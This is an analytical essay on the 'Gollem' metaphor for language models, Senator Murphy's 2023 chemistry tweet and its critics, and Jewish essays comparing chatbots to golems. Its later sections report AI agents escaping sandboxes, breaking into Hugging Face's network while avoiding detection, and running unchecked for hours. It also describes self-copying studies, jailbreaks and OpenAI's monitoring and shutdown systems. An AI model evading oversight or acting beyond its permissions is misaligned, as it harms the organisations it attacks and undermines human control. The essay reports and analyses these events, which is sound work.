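Kosinski had argued that either language models have theory of mind or the tests that psychologists have used for decades don't measure it. Ullman thinks this is a false choice, because a test can work for children and fail for machines that get their answers in another way. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplication problems correctly but can't multiply 213 by 261, he argues, we should suspect that it has memorized the small ones, rather than say that it is 99% successful at multiplying. This seems right as a reply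 to anyone who says that a model has the mind of a nine-year-old, but the models were still clearly improving at theory-of-mind questions.

Kosinski's later version of the study, published in 2024, partly addressed the problem. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that a model couldn't have memorized them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. This made it three years "younger" than the weaker model in the talk, which suggests that these ages depend on the test as much as on the model.

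Other researchers have found that GPT-4 did as well as adults on stories about false beliefs, and better than people at understanding irony. The 2026 survey still advises caution, because success on neatly structured stories may overstate how well a model performs elsewhere. All these results also concern models that companies have since replaced. Ullman expected this, and complained that by the time someone shows a system can't do something, a new system arrives and people say it can.

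### Chemistry

Harris said that ChatGPT had turned out to be better at research chemistry than many AI systems that developers had trained for that purpose. The most likely source is a preprint from February 2023, *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, which compared GPT-3 with specialized models at predicting the properties of molecules and materials, such as how well a substance dissolves. *GPT-3 for Chemical Research*, the University of Jena's press release about the published version, says GPT-3 often did better than the specialized models.

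If this was the study, Harris got an important part of it wrong, because the model did not silently teach itself chemistry. The researchers used GPT-3, not ChatGPT. In an earlier workshop paper, *Is GPT-3 all you need for machine learning for chemistry?*, Jablonka, Schwaller and Smit explain that they fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on a few examples from a chemistry dataset. The surprise was how few examples they needed. That is still a remarkable result, since a specialized model usually takes a lot of expertise to build.

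The study also doesn't support Harris's claim that the companies had given the public dangerous chemical know-how. Predicting a property of a molecule is a different skill from making the molecule, and the researchers weren't testing for misuse. Harris may have had another study in mind.

### Three meanings of "nobody gave it"

People who say that nobody gave a model some ability may mean that nobody programmed it by hand, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody wanted it. Researchers have also used the word "emergent" inconsistently. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) notes that some have used it for any ability a model wasn't explicitly trained for, while others reserve it for sharp, unpredictable jumps.

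The claim that nobody programmed a language model's new ability was true in 2023 and is true now, but it applies to almost everything the model does, including its grammar. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* that, during training, a separate program compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, then adjusts the parameters to make the right word more likely, without anyone writing a rule for adding numbers or conjugating verbs.

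Senator Murphy's tweet about chemistry, as Gizmodo quotes it, went from "nobody programmed it" to "it decided to teach itself". The second claim doesn't follow from the first. No model decides to teach itself, because people choose the text and run the training.

Developers also do much more deliberate teaching than the talk suggested. Mitchell describes extra training for conversation, code and hard math problems, much of it based on the judgments of human workers. A model in 2026 that writes good code is doing something its developers worked hard to teach it. In this respect, the name "Gollem" fits today's models worse than it fit GPT-3.

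Harvard Gazette (2026) reports one exception. The physicist Alex Lupsasca gave a new ChatGPT model a calculation about black holes that he thought only a handful of people in the world could have done. The model finished in under thirty minutes. OpenAI had concentrated on coding and hadn't taught the model complex physics, but the skills may overlap, so the training in coding could have helped. OpenAI then sped up the launch of a science program, so later models' skill in physics will be less accidental.

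The claim that nobody predicted these abilities was true of a fair number of particular tasks in 2023, though the scoring objection suggests that people could have predicted some of them with better measurements. It is still partly true. Developers can expect a larger or better-trained model to improve overall, but they can't list in advance everything it will be able to do.

Developers can't list everything a model will fail at either, and the golem comparison leaves this out. Mitchell calls current abilities "jagged" because a model may solve a very hard problem and then get an easier one wrong. In one experiment, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to simple arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. Newer models may well ignore such remarks, but a model's success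 at one task is still a poor guide to its success at a similar one, though with people it is usually a better guide.

The claim can also mean that nobody wanted the ability. The talk had the least evidence for this meaning, although most of its alarm depended on it. Few people would object to a computer that can add or answer questions in Persian. Skill in chemistry is useful to chemists and worrying only if someone might use it to do harm.

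Wei and colleagues list several better examples from the time, in which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one test, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods. Larger models also memorized more of their training text, and they could do worse on ambiguous questions in a test of social bias. But on a multiple-choice version of the falsehood test, the largest version of another model, Gopher, did much better than the smaller ones.

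Unwanted abilities remain a problem. Companies train their models at length to refuse dangerous requests, but Mitchell writes that users can still trick them into supplying the forbidden information. The models have this information because it was in their training text, and the later training only makes them less likely to reveal it. This problem is closer to the golem legend than arithmetic abilities are, because the makers are trying to restrain something they have already made.

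### From chatbots to agents

Harris's statement that he didn't mean anything "agentic" fit the chatbots of March 2023 fairly well. Companies now also sell language models as agents. A developer connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and gives it a goal. The model chooses a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. Harris's disclaimer doesn't fit these products, and the critics' description of a model as a formula covers only one step of what an agent does.

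Companies gave language models the ability to act by building tools, connecting the models to them and training the models to use them. Unplanned abilities matter more in the resulting agents, which may be able to use an unwanted skill that a chatbot could only tell a user about.

The arithmetic of the ten-digit answer also applies to agents. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. The calculation is rough, because real agents can sometimes notice and fix their errors. Still, an improvement of less than one percentage point per step can turn an agent that usually fails at a long task into one that usually finishes it, which will look like a new ability to the person who assigned the task.

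## How did lawmakers, researchers and viewers receive the talk and its new word?

A United States senator repeated the chemistry story less than three weeks after Harris told it in San Francisco. He left out the word "gollem" and added the idea of a machine that makes decisions. A few viewers used the word, some of them admiringly.

### A senator's tweet

On 26 March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told his more than one million Twitter followers that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. The political site Hot Air (2023) complained that he didn't say whether he had seen this himself or read it somewhere. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* traces the claim to Harris and Raskin's presentation. The article relies on one unnamed source, but the attribution is very probably right because the tweet follows the talk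 so closely.

| Murphy's tweet | The nearest thing in the talk |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry." | Harris said that gollems had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry" |
| "It wasn't built into the model." | Raskin said that the knowledge was "just in the model" and that people found it after the release |
| "Nobody programmed it to learn complicated chemistry." | Harris said that ChatGPT beat many systems that developers had trained for research chemistry |
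| "It decided to teach itself" | Nothing; Harris had said that he didn't mean machines with their own minds or goals |
| "then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked" | Harris said that the companies had given the public dangerous chemical know-how |
| "Something is coming. We aren't ready." | Harris wanted people to act before AI became as entangled with society as social media |

Murphy made two important changes: he said ChatGPT had made a decision, which Harris had ruled out, and he left out the companies. In the talk, companies gave the public access to the chemistry knowledge by releasing their models, but Murphy wrote that ChatGPT shared it itself. Harris deserves some of the blame for the first change, because "silently taught themselves" already comes close to saying "decided".

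Murphy also wrote "ChatGPT" where Harris had said "gollems", and the story worked just as well. Most of his readers had heard of ChatGPT, and experts could check what he said about it. The golem might still have helped in one respect, because people who know the legend expect a golem to have a maker, and the tweet doesn't mention one.

### The replies

AI researchers objected almost at once. Grady Booch, a software engineer known for developing a standard way of diagramming programs, told Murphy that his claim was "simply not true". Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, asked him not to spread misinformation, as Gizmodo (2023) reports. Melanie Mitchell called the tweet "dangerously misinformed" and added, "Every sentence is incorrect." She recalls in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that her reply got more likes than anything else she had tweeted, and that she wished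 she had worded it more politely. Twitter later attached a note to Murphy's tweet with context from readers.

Murphy replied a few hours later that it was easy and fun to "terminology shame" policymakers. He said he was pretty sure his premise was right, but he now described it as the danger of outsourcing so many human functions to AI. This is a different claim, which could be true even if ChatGPT could not do chemistry.

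In further tweets, Murphy said that of course AI doesn't learn the way a human does, that he had been using shorthand, and that he wasn't talking about AI "going rogue". Harris had said something similar about gollems. Both men described a machine that acted on its own, and both denied meaning that. Harris's denial came several minutes before his chemistry story and Murphy's came after the complaints, so anyone who came across only the story missed the denial.

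Murphy also accused his critics of trying to bully policymakers out of regulating new technology. Mitchell writes that this made her feel terrible and somewhat angry, because she and many of the other critics wanted the same transparency and accountability from tech companies that he did. The other critics' comments support her, and the quarrel was mostly between people who wanted stricter rules. Emily Bender, a linguist who helped to coin "stochastic parrot", told Gizmodo that the industry badly needed regulation of data collection, automated decisions and accountability. Booch criticized OpenAI as well as Murphy.

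Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor who writes about bias in technology, was more forgiving. She described the exchange to Gizmodo as a lawmaker "learning in public" and saw nothing wrong with making mistakes while doing so.

### Was every sentence incorrect?

Mitchell was right about the sentence that mattered most, but she was wrong to dismiss all of them.

"Taught itself" is misleading because, as Mitchell told The Daily Beast, people supply the text. But researchers call this kind of training "self-supervised", since the right answers come from the text itself and not from human labels. Murphy's excuse that he was using shorthand seems fair on this point.

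The claim that chemistry wasn't built into the model is wrong if it refers to knowledge of chemistry, because, as Mitchell points out, the training data included lots of text about the subject. Outsiders couldn't tell exactly what the data included because OpenAI wouldn't disclose its sources, a refusal Booch called unethical.

As Murphy wrote in his third sentence, nobody programmed ChatGPT to learn complicated chemistry. Mitchell's own Yale Review essay supports him on this point.

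Murphy's claim that ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" is false. Mitchell writes that no agent inside the chatbot decides to do anything. Murphy's excuse that he was using shorthand doesn't work here, because "decided" doesn't stand for any step in the training. The rest of his sentence is also wrong. Bender told Gizmodo that ChatGPT answers the public's questions because OpenAI gave it an interface for that.

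The tweet's closing warning is a prediction and an opinion. The Daily Beast agreed with it and added that Murphy was one of the people who weren't ready.

Some of the critics' claims are harder to defend now. Bender told Gizmodo that these systems mimic human communication without understanding language, "much less" reasoning. Whatever one thinks about understanding, the claim about reasoning is hard to maintain now that a model can do an expert's black hole calculation in half an hour. The Daily Beast compared ChatGPT to a phone's predictive text and, in the same paragraph, misnamed the model behind it "GPT-3.4".

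Mitchell also told The Daily Beast that ChatGPT "doesn't decide anything" and has no intentions. That was a reasonable description of a chatbot in 2023, but it fits today's agents less well. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another organization's network, although nobody had instructed them to. People can argue about whether the models intended this, but they clearly chose steps that no human had chosen for them. The incident doesn't make Murphy right about ChatGPT in 2023, because its knowledge of chemistry came from training that OpenAI designed and ran.

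### A campaign of fear?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House on AI, told VentureBeat that an organized campaign was spreading fear of sentient AI and distracting people from the real problems. He didn't know who was behind it, and he thought Murphy was sincerely worried and had fallen into a trap.

As evidence he mentioned a "show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco with deep fakes". He may have meant *The A.I. Dilemma*, since Harris and Raskin had shown their slides in both cities and talked about faked voices. If so, he was half right. Harris and Raskin were certainly running a campaign and wanted to alarm people, but they did it openly, and they weren't warning about sentient AI.

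His complaint about priorities is stronger. He cited the finding that Black taxpayers were audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers, a problem he blamed on automated decisions and one that has nothing to do with sentience. He also said that people would get hurt if somebody used ChatGPT to run a suicide hotline, and that it would be better to set strict rules for such systems than to wait.

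Venkatasubramanian also blamed ChatGPT's design for part of the confusion. It showed three dots while it was "thinking", as a messaging app does when a friend is typing, and then displayed its answer word by word. He considered this deceptive. The design may help explain why a senator found it natural to write that a program had decided something.

### Where Murphy stands now

Murphy kept working on AI and now attributes the bad intentions to the companies. In a newspaper essay that July, Murphy (2023) returned to the theme of not being ready. He argued that people hadn't been ready for what social media algorithms would do to children and probably weren't ready for the "spiritual loss" of handing human activities over to computers.

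In March 2025 Murphy visited Silicon Valley and met AI companies, investors, whistleblowers and academics, according to Axios (2025). The companies and investors told him that beating China was worth it whatever the consequences. In an essay that June, he called the claim that regulation would make the United States lose to China a "fraud", and said the companies were really racing each other to market. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, describes Murphy as a key voice on an issue few in Congress speak about. Murphy told Perrigo that taking the threat to jobs seriously would be good politics for either party.

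Senator Murphy's proposals have become more specific. In October 2025 he co-sponsored the GUARD Act, which would ban AI chatbots for children, make companies check users' ages, and require chatbots to tell people they aren't talking to a human. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he asked for watermarks on AI-generated content, according to his office's *Murphy In Munich On AI*. He has also introduced a bill with Senator Brian Schatz to undo President Trump's order against state AI laws. At a hearing on AI in schools, he suggested experts should approve AI products before teachers get them. He told the witnesses that AI companies have "an underlying motivation of addiction and profit expansion", according to his office.

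This is much closer to what Murphy's critics wanted in 2023, when Bender asked who would be accountable if ChatGPT gave people false information. It is also close to the talk's argument about the race between companies. Murphy may have taken some of this from Harris and Raskin, but by 2025 he had heard a lot about the race from the companies.

He still exaggerates. When the senators announced the GUARD Act, he said that a third of children have "deep, intimate relationships" with chatbots, and that suicides and serious self-harm linked to chatbots were "becoming a norm". WSHU's *Blumenthal, Murphy introduce bipartisan bill to ban AI chatbots for kids* (2025) quotes both statements and reports no evidence for either.

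### Viewers who recommended the talk

Many viewers told other people to watch the talk. Boing Boing (2023) recommended it on 31 March as a "reality check", to be taken with a grain of salt. The writer found it alarmist in places but didn't think that was wrong, and warned that three weeks of new developments had already dated it. The post also says there is no way we will slow down, though Harris mainly asked for a slower release of new models.

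Dave Rupert, on his personal website, called the same talk "sober" and "non-doomerist", although the video opens with the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they can't control AI. Rupert repeated that figure and found it worrying. He was impressed by the comparison with nuclear weapons, where countries had managed to coordinate. His own worries were about trust, faked media and chatbots as people's closest friends.

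Rupert also liked the pun. He asked whether it was too late to pull the *shem* out of the golem's mouth, meaning whether anyone could still stop the technology. Harris and Raskin had left this part of the legend out, so he must have known it from elsewhere.

Jarche (2023), a blogger who writes about learning at work, adopted the talk's new word, calling the technology "Gollem-class AIs." He ranked watching the talk alongside first seeing a web page in 1994, and said it had shaken his understanding of machine learning. One point that struck him was that "Gollems already create new capabilities for themselves without human input."

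This goes beyond Harris's explanation of the word, because in Jarche's version the gollem creates the abilities itself. A reader then commented that it was very scary that people don't know what these capabilities are and have no way to find out. Murphy dropped the word and Jarche kept it, but both described a machine that improves itself on purpose or at least without help. So the word probably didn't cause the misunderstanding, and Harris's one-sentence disclaimer didn't prevent it. The talk's repeated descriptions of models as doing things to themselves are a more likely cause.

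Jarche also wrote that the logic behind the gollem is to increase its capabilities and entangle itself with human society. In the talk, that was the monster's motto, not the gollem's, and *GPTs and other gollems* confuses the two in the same way. Since both an admirer and an opponent made this mistake, the speakers probably didn't distinguish the two clearly enough.

A reader later added a criticism by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, to the comments under Jarche's post. Whittaker thought that Harris and Raskin promoted AI companies' hype by not questioning their marketers' claims, and that the remedies they proposed left the companies' business models largely intact. The charge of promoting hype is a bit too harsh, because several of the talk's examples came from researchers outside the companies, though Harris and Raskin did exaggerate them. Her criticism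 of the remedies is stronger, since slower releases and checks on who gets access would leave the companies selling the same products for the same reasons. Liability might change more, since companies would have to pay for harm caused by their carelessness.

### The bogeyman and the like button

Among criticisms of the talk that discuss the new word, *GPTs and other gollems*, from December 2023, is the most detailed. It calls the gollem a "bogeyman" and accuses Harris and Raskin of distracting people from real problems such as bias, lost jobs, misinformation and errors in medical diagnosis.

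The essay's main argument, that the speakers mistook language models for social media algorithms, rests partly on how companies make money. Social media companies need people's attention because they earn their money from advertising. The essay argues that language models have no equivalent of like buttons or scroll time. In its account, a model learns from text before anyone uses it, doesn't take yesterday's prompts into account today, and is simply meant to give a relevant answer. The essay concludes that the gollem is not dangerous without engagement and advertising to drive it.

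This is still right as a description of how a model learns to predict text, which doesn't involve keeping anybody company. But people use the model as part of a product, and the company that sells it decides how the chatbot talks, what it remembers and when it ends a conversation. Several chatbots now carry over details from earlier conversations, so the point about yesterday's prompts is out of date. A company can also want people to keep talking, even if the model has no such goal, because regular users are more likely to pay.

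Harris had predicted this in the talk, saying that companies would compete to make their chatbot a user's closest friend. On this point he was more farsighted than his critic. By 2026 senators from both parties were writing bills about chatbot companionship. *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, cites children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship. *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (2026), from Senator Kim's office, announces a bill that would ban companion chatbots from engaging in romantic or emotionally manipulative interactions with minors.

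Maria Raine, whose sixteen-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, spoke at the announcement of the GUARD Act. She blames ChatGPT, which she says coached him over several months. She said that OpenAI had twice weakened its safety guardrails before his death, and that she and her husband believe it did so to keep people talking. The harm she describes is what Venkatasubramanian had feared from a chatbot on a suicide hotline, though ChatGPT was not set up as one.

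Her account of OpenAI's motive is an accusation by a grieving parent, and the bills show what worries lawmakers. Neither proves that any company has trained a chatbot to maximize the time people spend with it. But even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that objected to the GUARD Act as too heavy-handed, told WSHU that it favored "curbs on manipulative design". The essay was right that a language model doesn't come with a goal like engagement, but too quick to conclude that products built on one wouldn't have that goal.

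### How far the word spread

Harris and Raskin got a good deal of attention in Washington. *POLITICO* interviewed them for its technology podcast under the title *How to confront the 'AI dilemma'*. Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'* reports that Harris was one of the experts at the Senate's first AI Insight Forum in September 2023, where lawmakers also heard from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The talk only partly explains this attention, because both men were already well known from *The Social Dilemma*.

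The word caught on much less in the press. The Daily Beast, Gizmodo and VentureBeat all covered Murphy's tweet at length without using it, although The Daily Beast knew about the talk. Mitchell's long post about that week doesn't use it either. The word does appear on the personal websites of Jarche and Rupert and in *GPTs and other gollems*, whose writer needed the name to attack it. These few articles and posts can't show how often people used the word in forums or research papers, but they suggest that journalists could report the claims without it.

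Senators have also warned about AI without using the word "gollem". Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become ‘Monster on the Loose’* (2026) reports a warning from Senator Ruben Gallego that readers can understand without knowing any folklore. In a November 2026 letter published by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper asks his party's leaders to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on "Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning AI systems that make themselves more capable without human control. Raskin raised a version of that worry in 2023 when he asked how to feed a gollem that runs out of data.

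The spelling "Gollem" can't have helped, because it looks like a mistake on the page and nobody can hear the second *l* in a talk. Rupert wrote the pun as "GLLM" and explained that it was pronounced "golem". Other listeners may have written "golem", and their use of the word would look the same as that of a writer who had never seen the talk and was thinking of the Prague legend.

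## What do the Jewish essays that call chatbots golems warn of?

Writers in the Jewish press have mostly used the golem without Harris and Raskin's spelling and with much more of the legend. They include the rabbi, the letters and the flooded kitchen, which the talk left out. They disagree about what the story warns of. Some fear a servant that does exactly what people tell it, others fear one that has stopped obeying, and several worry more about the people who made it.

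### The servant that follows orders

In *ChatGPT, the latest golem*, Shragge (2023) compared ChatGPT to the golem of Prague about four months after the chatbot's release. Ben Shragge is the digital editor of the Hamilton Jewish News, a community newspaper. In his version of the kitchen story, the golem keeps pouring water until it bursts into the courtyard and the Maharal orders the golem to stop. Shragge argues that ChatGPT also takes commands at face value. It can draft emails and debug code, which he calls the white-collar equivalent of fetching water, but somebody has to watch it.

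Shragge's explanation uses three Hebrew words for parts of intelligence. Golems were said to have some *da'at* (knowledge), but no *chokhmah* (wisdom) or *binah* (understanding). Shragge matches *da'at* with "data". ChatGPT had picked up statistical patterns from its training text, but it had no experience of the world or sense of right and wrong, so it stated falsehoods with confidence. As evidence, he notes that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned ChatGPT's answers because too few were correct. He also cites researchers at NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, who had got the chatbot to produce false stories on controversial topics 80 percent of the time.

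Stack Overflow complained that ChatGPT couldn't do what users asked, whereas NewsGuard found that it could and did. Only NewsGuard's finding is about obedience, and that obedience isn't very literal, since a chatbot that writes a conspiracy theory on request does what the user meant. Most of what Shragge fears, including scams, propaganda and malware, comes from chatbots taking orders from almost anyone, while the golem of Prague took orders from one rabbi and his household.

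Rabbi Ben Newman, who wrote a book encouraging clergy to use AI, tells the same story in a much friendlier spirit. In *Inscribing the Digital Golem*, he writes that AI "does not choose—it executes", and that the danger comes when people forget to tell it to stop. He wants clergy to edit and rewrite whatever a chatbot drafts for them, but his own essay shows how easily mistakes can get through. Two passages read like a chatbot's replies to requests for changes, and one of them offers "a revised, extended Section V". Newman is open about using AI to organize his writing, and the slip did no harm. The chatbot had done what it was asked, but nobody checked the result before publication.

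Rabbi Richard Baroff's *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?* links the golem's literalness to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He asks how we can be sure that a machine understands both what we are telling it to do and what we do not intend. Aish's *AI and the Golem* (2025) makes the same link through a well-known thought experiment in which an AI ordered to make as many paperclips as possible tries to turn the whole planet into paperclips.

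The flooded kitchen is mostly wrong as a description of chatbots in 2026. A language model learns from text in which people constantly leave obvious things unsaid, and human raters then reward it for helpful answers, so it has become rather good at inferring what people mean. If you ask one to plan how to fill a barrel, the plan will stop when the barrel is full, even if you don't say so.

The serious trouble this year has come from agents that did things nobody asked for. In July, OpenAI models broke into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* (Hollander, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part and that some of their steps were meant to avoid human detection. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed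 cases in which their models got into real organizations during tests.

A less dramatic example comes from inside OpenAI, where a model working through long tasks had sometimes taken actions its users didn't want. OpenAI built a monitor that watches the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. When the company replayed some of the earlier cases, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor.

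One could still call this literalness if the agents were pursuing their task and ignoring every limit that nobody had spelled out. They would then be a bit like the paperclip maker, and Baroff's question about what we do not intend would be a good one. The hiding is harder to explain as literalness. The golem in the kitchen had no idea that anyone would mind the water, but a system that avoids detection behaves as though it has some idea that people would object, so clearer instructions may not be enough.

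### The servant that grows

Aish also uses the version of the legend in which the golem keeps growing until it endangers the Jews it was supposed to defend. The writer compares this to AI systems that copy themselves onto new servers to avoid deletion, and compares the violent golem to an AI whose priorities drift away from ours. Baroff likewise describes golems that turn into monsters their makers no longer control, though he doesn't mention them growing, only that they are very large.

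The golem of Chelm grew, but there was still only one golem to stop, whereas someone who wanted to stop a self-copying AI would have to find every copy. The evidence is also weaker than the comparison suggests. In the studies that Aish describes, the systems that copied themselves had been given the task of preserving themselves, so the studies showed that the systems were able to copy themselves but not that they were inclined to. The ability is still worrying, because somebody could give an AI that task on purpose.

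Dauber, whose essay on the history of golems came up earlier, reads the Chelm story as a case of too much computing power. The rabbi follows the procedure correctly but fails to foresee what such a powerful ingredient will do, as if someone had wired a modern motherboard into a Mac Classic, a small Apple computer from 1990. Dauber also argues that making a golem requires the name of God, which nobody can control, so the maker lacks control from the start.

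This fits the golem of Chelm, but it's too strong as a rule about golems in general or about AI. The medieval pietists also used holy names and letters, and their golems went back into the earth when their makers had finished. AI developers choose how much computing power to put into a model, and they can choose less.

That choice is the biggest difference between a language model and the golem of Chelm, which grew a little every day without Rabbi Elijah doing anything. He could destroy it, but he couldn't keep it small. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developers finish training it, and it gets more capable when they train it further, build a new version or give it better tools. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from its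 sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

The golem comparison would fit AI better if systems could recursively improve themselves, the prospect that worried Senator Hickenlooper, because they could then grow without anyone having to decide on each step. Hollander lists recursive self-improvement among the things that make loss of control more likely.

In another version of the legend, the golem's growth begins with a decision. Craig Frank, who is writing a book called *Is AI Good for the Jews?*, retells Isaac Bashevis Singer's novel *The Golem* in QOSHE's *Digital Golem, Modern Fears* (2026). A rabbi named Leib makes a giant called Joseph to defend the Jews against the blood libel. Leib's wife persuades him to have Joseph dig up a hidden treasure to help the poor. After this misuse, Joseph grows out of control and begins to have human feelings and desires. This story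 fits a technology company better than the Chelm story does, because in it people with a good reason talk themselves into using something powerful for a purpose it wasn't made for.

The lawyer Joshua Freundel begins his essay in The Jewish Press with the Chelm golem. He wants leaders of Modern Orthodoxy, his own branch of Judaism, to work out an ethics of AI before "the AI golem grows too big to be contained". His examples are about growth in people's use of AI. Teachers make pictures of themselves studying with sages of the past, rabbis prepare lessons with chatbots, and companies advertise AI apps for Torah study. He worries that students will skip the hard work of interpretation, and that everyone is adopting a tool that is often wrong, damages the environment and depends on other people's stolen work.

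Freundel mentions that the ultra-Orthodox community had announced the month before a public fast and a complete ban on AI applications. He doesn't think a ban would work in his own community, but he credits the ultra-Orthodox for asking the question.

I am wary of his description of generative AI as a "fancy random number generator", which doesn't explain why anybody should fear it. But his kind of growth probably fits 2026 best, and it doesn't depend on what the machines want. Rabbi Michael Knopf writes in *AI Has No Ethical Guardrails. We Can't Unplug It. Now What?* that the technology is "already deeply embedded in modern life", so the practical question for most people is how to use it responsibly. Limits get harder to impose as more people come to rely on AI, much as the word on the Chelm golem's forehead got harder to reach as it grew.

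### The maker's responsibility

In QOSHE's copy of his essay, Frank says the golem story is about responsibility more than forbidden knowledge, and that it shows what happens when people create power without "the moral and communal structures to govern it". He sees the golem as a kind of security technology that a community in danger makes in a hurry.

In *The Neutral Tool Myth*, Frank objects to the excuse that AI is just a tool, like a hammer, and that the user is responsible for any harm. He argues that an AI system results from a long series of human choices. People choose which text to train it on and what it should be good at, such as keeping people's attention or avoiding legal trouble. Human raters then teach it whose idea of an acceptable answer to follow. Designers decide whether it will sound certain or admit doubt. Others decide to use it for brainstorming or for hiring, where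 a mistake can keep someone from getting a job. He thinks an AI system resembles an institution more than a tool, because it applies rules to huge numbers of people who often can't see those rules or appeal against them.

When an AI system is used in a high-stakes setting, he says, someone other than the algorithm or the user must be accountable. The blogger Dave Moskovitz (2026) blames many more people. He writes in *AI and Religion* that when a weapon running on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, kills a person, Musk and his shareholders kill that person too. When ChatGPT advises a teenager to take her own life, he holds OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its employees responsible. Anyone who trains or prompts a network of agents to hack a bank also shares responsibility, in his view.

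Sally Berkovic lists ten commandments for AI in *From the Golem to AI*, and she assigns responsibility differently in two of them. One makes the people who design, deploy and use AI answerable for the results. Four commandments later, she says that the responsibility for keeping AI ethical lies entirely with the developers.

I think most of the disagreement goes away once the cases are separated. The person who tells agents to hack a bank wants a crime, and excusing him because he is a user would be odd. Blaming the teenager, who is also a user, would be cruel. In July, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so the blame falls on the company that built them and set up the test. Frank's chain of choices fits the July case well because it doesn't require anyone to have wanted the outcome.

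Moskovitz's list is less helpful on how to divide the blame. An executive who approves a release has made a decision that a junior employee in the billing department hasn't, and someone who owns a little of the company through a pension fund may not know they own it. The legend doesn't help with this, because a golem has one maker, or a maker and a couple of companions.

Knopf makes the best case that ordinary customers bear some responsibility. Jewish law forbids people to strengthen the hands of wrongdoers, and he applies this to buying AI. If a company gains customers by dropping its ethical limits, its competitors will feel pressure to do the same. He therefore argues that buyers should look into what a company allows and buy elsewhere if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion, even without proof.

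Knopf tried this himself, switching from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude after Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's demand that it lift its bans on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Within days he read reports that the military had already used Claude in operations against Iran. He admits he still doesn't know whether he made the more ethical choice or only the less bad one. This approach is seriously limited because customers can judge only what has become public.

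Perhaps for that reason, Knopf turns to the biblical leader Nehemiah, who found rich people exploiting their neighbors during a crisis. Nehemiah called a public assembly and made them swear to stop. Knopf wants laws on what companies may build and what the military may use, and an international agreement like those on nuclear weapons.

Companies have started to build some of the structures that Frank says are missing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally these would be full "safety cases", thorough arguments from evidence like those in aviation, though the company calls that an aspiration for now. But OpenAI wrote these guidelines for its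 own kind of work after its own accidents, and Frank asked for "communal" structures, so his complaint still mostly holds on that point.

### The off switch

The golem's best-known practical feature is that someone can stop it. A Progressive rabbi writes in Jewish News' *Leap of faith* that Loew had luckily built in an "off switch", and that the first lesson of the story may be to have one for AI. Baroff asks whether we could turn our systems off in time. Knopf says we can't, because we have made our golem without the way to reverse it that Loew wisely built into his, and without deciding who would have the authority to use it.

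Words bring the golem to life and also stop it. When somebody changes *emet* ("truth") to *met* ("dead"), the golem must obey, but Dauber points out that telling a human enemy to drop dead is not an effective way to fight. In his view, people's ability to sidestep words separates the controller from the controlled.

Language models in 2026 fall somewhere in between. A chatbot will usually stop if you ask it to. But the models in the July incident got around the controls people had set for them, which is uncomfortably close to the sidestepping that Dauber attributed only to human beings.

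To stop his golem, Rabbi Elijah had to reach its forehead and erase the aleph that kept it going, rather than ask it to lie down. The equivalent for a language model is to cut off its access to computing power, which works whether or not the model cooperates.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to track its research jobs and halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on how serious the risk is. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time that job asks the model for output, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request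 if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because stored permissions take a moment to expire, and OpenAI is trying to shorten that delay.

The need for a reliable off switch became clear on 20 September. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in training found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about twelve minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff wanted to stop it and had some means of doing so, but they only managed to end it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

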